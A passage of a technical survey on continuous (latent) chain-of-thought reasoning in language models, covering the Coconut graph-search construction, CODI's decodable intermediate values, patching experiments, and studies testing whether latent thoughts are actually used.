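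The second layer does the search. It compares the current thought with the stored source of each edge, and the match is positive only if the thought contains that source. Attention therefore spreads evenly over the edges that leave the explored set, and the layer adds their targets to the thought. A feed-forward step then sets each node's coefficient to 1 if it exceeds a small threshold and to 0 otherwise, and the layer rescales the vector to length 1. The new thought contains V_{c+1}, and the process can repeat.

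A small example graph has five nodes, with edges from r to a and b, from a to c, and from b to d. The search starts with t_0, the embedding of r alone.

| Stage | r | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 |
| t_1, after filter and rescaling | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
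| t_2, after filter and rescaling | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

At the first step, two edges leave r. Each receives half the attention, and because the first layer rescaled the edge vectors by 1/√3, each target gets a coefficient of 1/(2√3), or 0.289. The filter raises both coefficients to match r's, so each of the three nodes has an inner product of 1/√3. At the second step, all four edges start inside the set, so each target receives 1/(4√3). This leaves c and d with coefficients one-fifth as large as those of a and b. The filter then gives all five nodes an inner product of 1/√5.

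To get an answer, the researcher adds an answer marker. In the first layer, this marker copies the last thought. In the second, it attends to the reasoning marker, which holds the two candidates, and adds them to the copied thought. Suppose the candidates are d and some node x that r cannot reach. Then x gets a coefficient of 1 for being a candidate, the other explored nodes get 1 for being in the thought, and d gets 2 because it is both. After rescaling, d has a coefficient of 2/√10, or 0.632, and everything else has 0.316 or less, so the model outputs d. Zhu and Hao compare this step to measuring a quantum superposition, which is where they get the term "superposition".

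In the example, each node's inner product falls from 1 to 0.577 to 0.447 as the set grows, and for a set of 100 nodes it would be 0.1. This weakening matters because real embeddings are not perfectly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.036. By that rough measure, each node's signal in a thought holding about 770 nodes would be no stronger than chance overlap. ProsQA graphs have about 23 nodes, well within that limit.

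The vector t_2 does not contain the route by which the search reached each node. If the last two edges ran from a to d and from b to c instead, both thoughts would be exactly the same, so recovering a route, and hence a plan, requires the list of edges. Distinguishing the frontier (c and d) from nodes that the search reached earlier requires comparing t_2 with t_1.

### D steps against n²

Zhu and Hao use the lemma to prove their theorem that D continuous thoughts are enough to solve reachability on a graph of diameter D. The diameter is the greatest distance, in edges, from any node to another it can reach. One set of weights works for every graph up to a chosen size. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the best result Zhu and Hao could cite was O(n²) steps for n nodes, from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

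The difference is largest for wide, shallow graphs. On a long chain of nodes, D is close to n and there is little to explore in parallel. A written chain of thought would also need at most D steps if it chose correctly at every fork, but a model that can't predict the correct branch has to try branches and backtrack.

The n² figure is an upper bound on the number of written steps needed, so fewer might suffice. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with input length is too few. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove the stronger result that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves, under standard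 assumptions, that latent reasoning has an advantage on problems that parallel computation can solve quickly.

However, the bound from Tomlinson and colleagues is not directly comparable to D. Their proof assumes that only a fixed amount of information can pass from earlier text to later text for each new token, whereas Zhu and Hao let the width of the vectors grow with the vocabulary, so that a single thought can hold a whole set of nodes. Much of the theoretical advantage of continuous thoughts comes from this extra capacity.

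### What the trained model learned

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. Zhu and Hao therefore trained a two-layer transformer with 768-dimensional vectors from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. They gave every node its own token and used Coconut's staged training. The model solved nearly all the test puzzles. When trained to write out its steps instead, the same network solved about 75%, and a 12-layer version solved 83%.

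They then checked whether the trained model worked like the construction. In the first layer, the end-of-edge markers put nearly all their attention on the edge's own source and target, as predicted. For the second layer, they summed the attention each edge received across all heads while the model generated each thought. "Frontier" edges start from the nodes the search has just reached, and "optimal" edges are the frontier edges on the correct path.

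| Edges | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The trained model gave reachable edges far more attention than unreachable ones, as the theory requires. But among reachable edges, it favoured those on the frontier, and favoured those on the correct path even more.

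The thoughts themselves showed the same preference. Zhu and Hao took the inner product of each thought with every node's embedding, and got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. At the first thought, frontier nodes averaged 5.1 to 5.4 and nodes on the correct path 6.4 to 6.8, while unreachable nodes were slightly below zero. (These values can exceed 1 because trained vectors need not have length 1.) By the fourth thought, the frontier average had fallen to about 2.2, and nodes on the correct path averaged 9.0 to 9.6. So the search starts broad and narrows, whereas the lemma describes a set that only grows.

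The extra weight on the correct path might reflect the training data, which always showed the correct next node. To find out, Zhu and Hao trained another model whose target at each intermediate stage was a random node from the frontier. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts had a similar distribution of weights, including the emphasis on the correct path. Zhu and Hao leave this unexplained. Training on the final answer, which both models received, may be enough to give promising nodes extra weight.

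These averages are good evidence that information about the frontier can be decoded from the thoughts, but weaker evidence that each thought holds many candidates at once. If every thought held only one or two frontier nodes, and these varied between puzzles, the frontier average would still be well above the average for unreachable nodes. The paper also reports no intervention on the thoughts. To test whether the model uses each node as it is used in the construction, one could subtract b's embedding from t_1 in the five-node graph and check whether d disappears from t_2 while c remains.

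### Why training keeps several candidates alive

Standard Coconut training shows the model one correct path per puzzle, so it is surprising that the model also tracks others. In September 2025, Zhu, Hao and colleagues offered an explanation in *Emergence of Superposition*, based on how one quantity changes during training. They analysed a simplified second layer, with linear attention and no feed-forward step, and assumed the first layer had already learned to copy the edges.

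The quantity is the index-matching logit, μ. It sets how strongly a thought that contains a node attends to the edges leaving that node. If λ_u is the coefficient of node u in the current thought, then the coefficient of node v in the next one is

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where the sum runs over all nodes u with an edge to v. If μ is zero, the thought never gains a new node. If μ is positive, every neighbour of the explored set enters, and a neighbour with more incoming edges gets more weight.

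A node's number of incoming edges is a poor guide to whether it leads to the right answer. Suppose two edges lead from the explored set to a new node x, and one leads to another new node y. When all explored nodes have the same coefficient λ, the model's probability for x is e^{λμ} times its probability for y. At λμ = 1, the split between the two is 73 to 27, so the model still gives both substantial weight. At λμ = 10, x gets more than 99.99%. If the destination lies beyond y, the model has effectively lost it only because x had one more edge.

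It therefore matters whether μ keeps growing. Zhu and colleagues show that under Coconut's training it changes at a rate

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d_\star - F(\mu)$$

Here d⋆ is the number of edges from the explored set into the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As μ rises, the model puts more probability on well-connected nodes, so F rises towards the count for the best-connected node. If the correct node has fewer edges than that, F reaches d⋆ at some finite μ and μ stops growing. The single correct path in the training data therefore limits μ, because more confidence in well-connected nodes would lower the model's score whenever the correct node is less connected.

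The bound fails when the correct node is itself among the best connected, and μ then grows without limit. This does no harm if all the candidates are tied, because μ then favours none of them. μ also grows without limit if training rewards the model for putting probability on any reachable node, because nothing then penalizes it for favouring the well-connected ones.

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model and tracked the difference in attention logits between frontier edges and other edges. This difference rose during the first stage of training and levelled off near 60 after about 125 epochs (passes through the training data). The second stage needed far fewer epochs, and the model then also favoured the frontier at its third and fourth thoughts, which it had not yet been trained to produce. This suggests it had learned a general expansion step that it could repeat.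 The finished model solved 96.2% of the test puzzles.

They also trained a model with a loss that rewarded any frontier node. As predicted, the logit difference at the first thought kept climbing. Yet this model scored 99.0%, slightly better than the one whose logit stayed bounded. The theory explains how a model trained on a single path can keep several candidates, but a bounded logit doesn't seem necessary for solving puzzles of this size.

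In further runs, the result was sensitive to the set-up. Halving the model's width cut accuracy from 98.8% to 62.0%, which fits the idea that many nodes have to share one vector, but doubling or halving the learning rate lowered accuracy about as much. A 12-layer model reached 67.4% with the default settings and 99.6% after longer training at a lower learning rate. Some of these failures clearly come from the difficulty of training, so the narrow model's low accuracy can't be attributed to its smaller vectors alone.

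### What the researchers had to know

These thoughts were easy to read partly because the prompt lists every edge, so anyone can compute which nodes are reachable after each step and compare them with the vector. The prompt also names the root and the two candidates, so an ordinary graph search finds the correct path, and with it the optimal nodes. For most real problems, nobody has a list of the possible next steps or knows which ones are correct.

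The thoughts were also easier to interpret because each node had its own token, so a single inner product could show whether a thought contained that node. In Hao and colleagues' original model, "lempus" was a string of word fragments, and a step like "take the second road after the bridge" has no embedding. The theoretical papers also studied small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle, so the models' thoughts had little else to represent. A general-purpose model might store a search frontier alongside tone, grammar and much else.

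Without the graph, a researcher could still rank all the node embeddings by their inner product with a thought, much as the logit lens does, and see new nodes appear near the top from one thought to the next. This would give a list of candidate nodes but not the edges between them. Zhu and Hao also started with a precise prediction, and testing one is much easier than searching an unfamiliar vector for whatever it might contain.

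*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method for training a model to solve graph reachability with continuous thoughts, using only final answers and no written solutions, by ordering the training puzzles by difficulty. Because the model isn't trained to match its thoughts to written steps, there is less reason to expect each thought to correspond to a step that a person would write.

In the construction, the thoughts don't encode the objective, which is to reach the destination. The two candidate destinations are used only at the answer marker, so every thought would be the same if the question named different ones. But the trained model puts extra weight on the correct path, which suggests that its thoughts do depend on the destination. One could test this directly by keeping the graph and root fixed, changing the candidates, and checking whether the extra weight moves to the new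 correct path. Neither theoretical paper reports such a test.

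## 2025: intermediate values in the thoughts of CODI

Word problems suit the logit lens better than category puzzles because each step produces a number, and a small number is usually a single token. In 2025, several groups studied models trained with CODI, a method that appeared two months after Coconut, and found the intermediate values of short problems in particular thoughts. One group also showed that replacing a value could change the answer in the predicted way.

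### One model as teacher and student

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single set of weights as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model receives a question with its written solution and learns to predict the steps and the answer. As the student, it receives only the question, produces six continuous thoughts between a start marker and an end marker, and learns to predict the answer. Each thought passes through a small two-layer network before returning to the model as input.

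Both roles end with the phrase "The answer is:", and the training links them at the colon. There, Shen and colleagues compare the student's hidden vector with the teacher's at every layer and penalize the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \left|\, \mathrm{sg}[h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

M is the number of layers. The "stop gradient" operation, sg, holds the teacher's vector fixed in this term, so the penalty pulls the student towards the teacher and not the other way round. The full training loss is a weighted sum of the three parts:

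$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$$

Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the teacher's vector there can draw on every written step just before the answer. Using a simplified form of attention, they show that the written steps add a shift to this vector. The student has to produce a similar shift from its thoughts. CODI's training requires only that the six thoughts together bring the student's vector close to the teacher's, so the model can divide the work among them in any way. Coconut's staged training, by contrast, removes written steps one at a time.

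Shen and colleagues removed the last written step from the training solutions because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its vector at the colon would carry little of the reasoning. When they left the last step in, the accuracy of the GPT-2 version fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Since the model was trained on solutions that stop one step short of the answer, there is no reason to expect the answer itself to appear when researchers decode its thoughts.

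On GSM8k, a set of grade-school math word problems, CODI was nearly as accurate as written reasoning with GPT-2. The gap was somewhat wider with Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times larger. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | 44.1 | 61.6 |
| CODI | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Answers only | 19.1 | 30.9 |

Without the penalty at the colon, the GPT-2 version scored 24.5%. It could still write out its steps well, but little of that ability carried over when it reasoned in vectors.

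### Step results among the top words

Shen and colleagues multiplied each thought by the model's word embeddings, as the logit lens does, to see what it contained. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and his total through Wednesday is 41. The steps are 4 × 6 = 24 for Tuesday, 4 + 24 = 28 for the first two days, and 41 − 28 = 13 for Wednesday. The top word was "24" at the start marker, "28" at thoughts 2, 4 and 6, and punctuation at thoughts 1, 3 and 5. The model answered 13, which was not among the top five words at any of these positions.

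Shen and colleagues then took all the problems CODI answered correctly and counted how often its top five words included the reference results. The rate was 97.1% for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. They didn't report the rate for wrong answers or for a model without continuous thoughts.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares CODI with a control, a GPT-2 model that has learned filler tokens in place of the thoughts, so no vector is ever fed back. Words decoded at the filler positions matched the reference results more often overall than words decoded from CODI's thoughts did, although the control solved 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%. A readable intermediate value therefore doesn't prove that the model reached it by feeding thoughts back, and models with more readable values don't necessarily solve more problems.

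Shen and colleagues also listed the ten tokens that each thought attended to most. In the Walt problem, the list at the start marker includes both the 4 and the 6 needed to compute 24. But these lists average attention over all heads and layers, so they can't show whether one part of the network fetched both numbers and multiplied them or different heads attended to the two numbers for unrelated reasons.

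To test whether the thoughts contributed more than the decoded numbers, Shen and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-2 models to write only those numbers before the answer, such as "20, 7, 27" before 9. These models scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when the text also included the operators, against 43.7% for CODI. Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns something richer than a list of results. They may be right, but CODI also trained on full equations as the teacher, and these models did not. Some of the difference could come from that training rather than from what the six vectors hold.

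### Three ways to answer

The same problem affects the answers-only baseline. Shen and colleagues trained it as a separate model that never saw a written step, so its 25-point deficit on Llama mixes the effect of not learning from written solutions with the effect of having no thoughts at test time. In December 2025, six interpretability researchers published the results of a short research sprint on CODI that separated the two effects.

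A single Llama 3.2 1B model was trained to answer in three modes, selected by control tokens: directly, after writing out its steps, or after producing six continuous thoughts. Because all three modes share the same weights, the direct mode also benefits from training on written solutions, and the difference in accuracy between the direct and continuous-thought modes shows what the thoughts add. The training data came from GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. MultiArith and SVAMP are two further sets of elementary word problems.

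| Mode | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Continuous thoughts | 41.6 | 66.9 | 83.3 | 48.5 |
| Written steps | 42.1 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 48.5 |

On GSM8k, the thoughts added about 5 points. The direct mode scored higher than Shen and colleagues' separate model (36.7% against 30.9%), which would be expected if training on written solutions helps even when the model doesn't write any. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the sprint's model had a different mix of training data and scored much lower than the original CODI in its other modes. The 15-point gain on MultiArith is the best evidence that the thoughts help, though they added nothing on CommonsenseQA.

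*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* repeats the three-mode test with CODI on an enlarged version of GSM8k. The latent mode scored 5.9 points higher than the direct mode on GPT-2 but 2.4 points lower on Llama 3.2 1B. On logic puzzles, the two modes scored nearly the same. So even on arithmetic, a model can contain readable intermediate values and still do about as well without them.

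Deleting the thoughts from a finished model has a larger effect. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, this cut CODI's accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6% on GPT-2 and from 44.6% to 23.5% on Llama. But those models had not been trained to answer without thoughts, so part of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar format. The three-mode model is the fairer comparison because it was trained to answer directly.

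### Eight, sixteen, twenty-four

For a closer look at the thoughts, the sprint's researchers wrote 20 templates for problems with three steps and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. Most of their results cover 1,000 such prompts. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 additional people. The solution is

$$3 + 5 = 8, \qquad 8 \times 2 = 16, \qquad 8 + 16 = 24$$

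Six rounds of feedback give seven vectors, because the marker that opens the thinking already produces one. Under the logit lens, the third vector clearly showed 8 and the fifth showed 16. Most of the other vectors gave no word a high probability. The total, 24, did not appear, which is consistent with the training solutions leaving out the last step.

Across the whole set of prompts, the two intermediate values had high probability at these two positions even when the model answered wrongly. On those prompts, the model must have either made the mistake later, perhaps in the final addition, or not used the values. Monitoring these vectors would therefore not have shown whether the answer was right.

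Latent states are rarely easier to read than this. Even someone without the solution would probably have noticed the 8 and the 16, because so little else stood out. But they would have needed the question to work out that 16 is the number of new recruits and that the model was about to add it to 8.

The researchers also varied the number of feedback rounds. Accuracy rose sharply at the fifth round and did not improve further at the sixth, although the model had always used six in training.

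### Replacing one value with another

To test whether the model used the intermediate values, the researchers overwrote one vector at a time. They put ten combinations of numbers into all 20 templates and tried three kinds of replacement: an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average over prompts with different intermediate values, and a random vector.

At the third and fifth positions, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, but the different-value average lowered it notably. At the other positions, neither average changed accuracy. Random vectors in the last two positions did not lower it either. This is unsurprising for the last vector, because the program that Shen and colleagues published ends the loop before feeding that vector back into the model, so the answer depends only on what attention has stored from the earlier positions.

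Averaging makes this a better test than copying a vector from a single prompt. A vector from one problem about a team might encode the team, the wording and all three numbers. Averaging over many stories should remove most of that and keep what the stories share, but it may not remove the original numbers. If most of the prompts with a sum of 8 reached it as 3 + 5, the average would also encode 3 and 5, and the model could add them again. The test can therefore separate a sum from its parts only to the extent that the prompts in each average reached that sum in different ways.

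Lower accuracy could also mean that the wrong vector merely disrupted the model's computation, so the researchers predicted a specific new answer. Suppose they replace the fifth vector in the team problem, which holds 16, with an average from prompts whose second value was 20. If the model uses the new value, it should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Nothing in the original problem leads to 28, and a prompt with 20 as its second value can have a different answer. For example, if 10 members each recruit 2 people, the answer is 30.

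The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a patch. It gave that answer much more often with a patch than with no patch or a random vector. This held for averages from the same template and from different templates, and when the researchers also replaced the residual stream at every layer of that position. The predicted answer was still fairly uncommon. The researchers point out that they had changed a single vector while the question still contained all the original numbers.

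If an average vector for 20, taken from templates on other subjects, can replace the 16 in the team problem, the model can use the number without the story it came from. The model must then get from the question what the number counts and what to do with it next. In the courier example, the equivalent vector would hold 25 but not "minutes elapsed at the station", so it would contain an intermediate value but no trace of a subgoal or a plan.

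### Are the vectors enough on their own?

Applying the logit lens to the question, the researchers found that the model had already computed some intermediate results, and sometimes the final answer, before the first thought. Patching the fifth vector therefore leaves a second source of the same information in place, which can counteract the patch.

To remove that source, they made 50 versions of each template with different numbers and averaged the model's activations over them. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back into this blurred prompt raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Thoughts averaged over other prompts did equally well if those prompts had the same intermediate values, but did not restore any accuracy if the values were different.

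The thoughts were thus enough for a little over a third of the model's normal accuracy. Almost all of that came from the two intermediate values, since the same-value averages carried little else that was relevant. The rest of the normal accuracy depended on the question. Some of the shortfall may be due to the problems themselves. The last step of the team problem needs only 8 and 16, but the last step of a problem like Walt's needs 41, which appears only in the question. Averaged activations are also unlike anything in the model's training, which could have impaired the model in other ways.

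### Storage and computation

At about the same time, another group, Peters, Goyal and colleagues, studied CODI using GPT-2. Their 2025 workshop paper, *Scratchpad Thinking*, describes an alternating cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them. The evidence comes from attention patterns, patching, and probes built on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden vector into a large set of features with only a few active at once. Interfering with the numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

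Both groups found numbers in every other vector and found that disturbing those numbers makes the answers worse. The sprint's researchers, who had used a larger model and different training data, learned of the other project only late in their own. They took the agreement as a sign that their findings were not specific to one set-up.

Which vectors store the values is less clear, partly because researchers number them differently. If we count the start marker as the first position, Shen and colleagues' thoughts 2 and 4 are the sprint's third and fifth vectors, so the readable values are in the same positions in both models. *Scratchpad Thinking* assigns storage to the even steps. If its numbering follows Shen and colleagues', the readable vectors are the ones that store values. The sprint's patching results fit this well, since patching in vectors with different values lowered accuracy only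 at the readable positions.

A later replication of the attention maps on GPT-2 suggested the opposite, that the readable vectors do the calculating and the unreadable ones store the results. In these maps, each unreadable vector attends most strongly to the vector before it, and later calculations attend to the unreadable vectors. The sprint's patches seem to count against this interpretation but don't rule it out, because after a patch overwrites an unreadable vector, attention in the following layers could copy the value from the vector before it again.

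In another follow-up, the author trained tuned lenses for the sprint's public model on 500 GSM8k problems and tried them on the team problem. Lenses trained on ordinary text worked better on the thoughts than lenses trained on the thoughts themselves, which suggests that CODI's vectors stay close to those of written tokens. Across problems, answers were detected most often at latents 2 and 4, regardless of how many top words the author counted. The numbering seems to start from zero, which would make these the third and fifth vectors again.

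The follow-up also reports that the tuned lens, unlike the logit lens, shows the final answer to the team problem in the odd-numbered latents. But the number it showed was 10, and the correct answer is 24. The model may have been working toward a wrong answer, since 3 + 5 + 2 is 10, or the lens may have picked up a by-product of the numbers in the question. The follow-up also found that the lens's predictions were most spread out at latents 3 and 5, and interprets this as a sign of active computation. But a spread-out prediction shows only that no word clearly stands out, which could equally happen because the lens can't read the vector.

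The alternation may not come from CODI's training. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports a similar pattern, with different strength and timing, in GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and in one trained only to write out its steps. The pattern was absent from the same paper's Llama 3.2 1B version of CODI. The sprint's model had the same base but different training data, and the sprint tested it on templates that always take three steps. A fixed alternation would be harder to see in an average over ordinary GSM8k problems, which vary in their number of steps. Separately trained CODI models can also differ in how concentrated their decoded word probabilities are. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that in its GPT-2 CODI, the ten most likely words typically hold at least 90% of the probability, while its Llama version spreads the same share over about 5,000.

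### Templates and a teacher that writes

The sprint's researchers describe their results as preliminary. Their templates fixed the number of intermediate values at two, so they knew what to look for and could easily locate each value. They do not know what the vectors would look like for problems with ambiguous or non-numerical steps. The model was small and trained on a narrow range of questions, and they think it plausible that more advanced models will be substantially harder to read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) finds that even CODI does not hold every intermediate value on longer chains.

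The sprint's researchers also suspect that CODI's thoughts are readable because the same weights learn to write out reasoning steps. An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this. When they trained a student against a separate, fixed teacher, so that the student never learned to write out steps, its thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. Accuracy also fell to 27.1%, so the thoughts may have been unreadable only because the student had learned little. Giving the student the writing task as well brought accuracy back to 42.2%. The sprint's researchers expect that the logit lens might work less well on a model that learned to reason in vectors purely by reinforcement learning, which would be rewarded for correct answers and have no such teacher or written solutions to match.

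The experimenters in all these studies could compute the correct intermediate values before looking for them. Finding a chain of steps without knowing the solution in advance takes a different method, which *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* introduced in 2026.

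## 2025–2026: are the continuous thoughts used?

The patching experiments on CODI showed that a model can use the numbers in its thoughts. The idea that Coconut's thoughts carry out a parallel search had not been tested this way, because Hao and colleagues and then Zhu and Hao had only read the vectors. From December 2025, several groups removed the thoughts, averaged them, or swapped them for thoughts from another question, and checked whether the answers changed. Fine-tuned models' answers hardly changed on the logic puzzles that had inspired the parallel-search idea.

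### Thoughts from the wrong question

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in written steps or in five continuous thoughts. The training data was PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about made-up categories. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and randomly swapped the reasoning between questions. Each model continued from the swapped reasoning as if it had produced it. The table gives, in percent, accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed.

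| Model | Written steps: before → after | Answers changed | Thoughts: before → after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

The models lost between 19 and 50 points when given another question's written steps, but at most 3.4 when given another question's continuous thoughts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning without them.

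The thoughts did have some effect, since LLaMA 3 8B changed about one answer in six. But its accuracy stayed the same, so the changes helped about as often as they hurt. We would expect this if the thoughts influence the model's answers without giving it any information about the question.

The test also puts continuous thoughts at somewhat of a disadvantage. The models learned to produce them on logic puzzles, which didn't teach them to store what an exam question on law or chemistry requires, whereas they could already write out steps after pretraining. A written solution to the wrong question may also argue for a particular option, which would mislead a model more than an unfamiliar vector would. The swap therefore shows that these thoughts carried little information about MMLU questions, but it doesn't show that a model's thoughts carry no information on the task it was trained for.

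### Personas and shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the models' persona. They trained linear probes to recognize a persona in the hidden vectors, then shifted the vectors just far enough to change the probe's classification. GPT-4o judged whether the model's opinions on various topics sounded like the intended persona, scoring them for happiness. In LLaMA 3 8B, shifting the vectors for the written steps raised the success rate from 26% to 100%, while shifting those for the thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate rose from 8% to 93.75% for the written steps and from 7.5% to 9.5% for the thoughts. In the other two models, shifting the vectors for the thoughts slightly lowered the success rate.

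This is weaker evidence than the swap. A cheerful tone is not an intermediate step, so the thoughts could encode a good search and still fail to carry the tone. A written chain probably also has many more tokens to intervene on than the five continuous thoughts.

In a third set of experiments, they tested whether Coconut training encourages shortcuts. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original data. They also trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, after adding a passage about the correct answer to each training question. That model scored nearly 100% when the test passage was about the right answer, 13% with no passage, and close to 0% when the passage was about a wrong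 answer. A model trained without the added passages scored slightly above 60% in every condition.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the continuous thoughts are responsible for the shortcut. The model followed misleading passages 20% of the time after the first epoch, which used only written steps, and nearly 100% of the time from the second epoch on, when training introduced continuous thoughts. But the second epoch also repeated the same misleading data, and they trained only Coconut models this way, so a model that kept writing its steps might have learned the shortcut just as thoroughly. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) finds shortcut behaviour to varying degrees in four latent methods, including Coconut and CODI, on math problems and ProsQA.

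### Stopping the thoughts early

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the thoughts on the tasks the models had been trained for. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and with CODI, using six thoughts, on PrOntoQA, ProsQA (the graph puzzles that Hao and colleagues built to require planning) and GSM8k-Aug (an enlarged set of grade-school math problems). They then cut the reasoning off after zero to five thoughts and made the model answer.

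The table shows the average share of its reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing. A model scores 0% if it gives its final answer with no thoughts and keeps that answer however many thoughts it is given.

| Dataset | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
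| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama 3.2 1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

On both sets of logic puzzles, then, the models had almost always settled on an answer before the first thought.

A model's confidence can change even when its answer doesn't, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tracked the probability of the final answer too. It was close to 1 from the start on the logic puzzles, and rose on GSM8k-Aug as the model got more thoughts. They also replaced every thought with the average thought at that position, which keeps the format the model was trained on but removes information specific to the problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the logic puzzles. On GSM8k-Aug, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25.0 points respectively on Llama.

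The three-mode comparison, in which one model learns to answer directly, with written reasoning or with continuous thoughts, suggests that training explains why Coconut did so much better on ProsQA than a model trained only on answers. The separately trained answers-only GPT-2 solved 76.0% of the puzzles, while the three-mode Coconut model solved 94.2% both with its thoughts and when it answered directly. For CODI, the scores in these two modes were within 0.4 points on both sets of puzzles.

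Coconut's thoughts made almost no difference on GSM8k-Aug in this comparison either. The GPT-2 model scored 22.1% with them and 22.4% without. This is consistent with the large drop from averaging because that test used a different model, the ordinary Coconut model, which scored 33.1% on these problems and had never learned to answer without thoughts. That model needs its thoughts, although another model can learn to reach part of its accuracy without any.

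PrOntoQA is a poor test of search for another reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can solve every puzzle in it by always moving to the category that belongs to the most other categories. That category is also the one the puzzle mentions most often, so a model could find it by counting words. Nobody has shown that the models do this, but a correct answer on PrOntoQA is no evidence that they searched.

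The same experiments also suggest a different reading of a result from Hao and colleagues, who found that probability concentrated on a single node between the first thought and the second but did not report which node. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, that node is the model's final answer. The concentration would then reflect the model's growing confidence in an answer it already had, rather than a search narrowing down.

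### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about fine-tuned models in the same month, but also found a case where the thoughts are needed. They used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small language models, on ProsQA. Then they removed all the thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers the model assigned a higher probability.

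| Fine-tuned model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |

To see what the thoughts contained, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens and sorted the nodes into the correct next step, wrong neighbours, the target and everything else. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node ranked highest until the last step, when the target did. In the Coconut model, the target ranked highest from the beginning. They think the model works out the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

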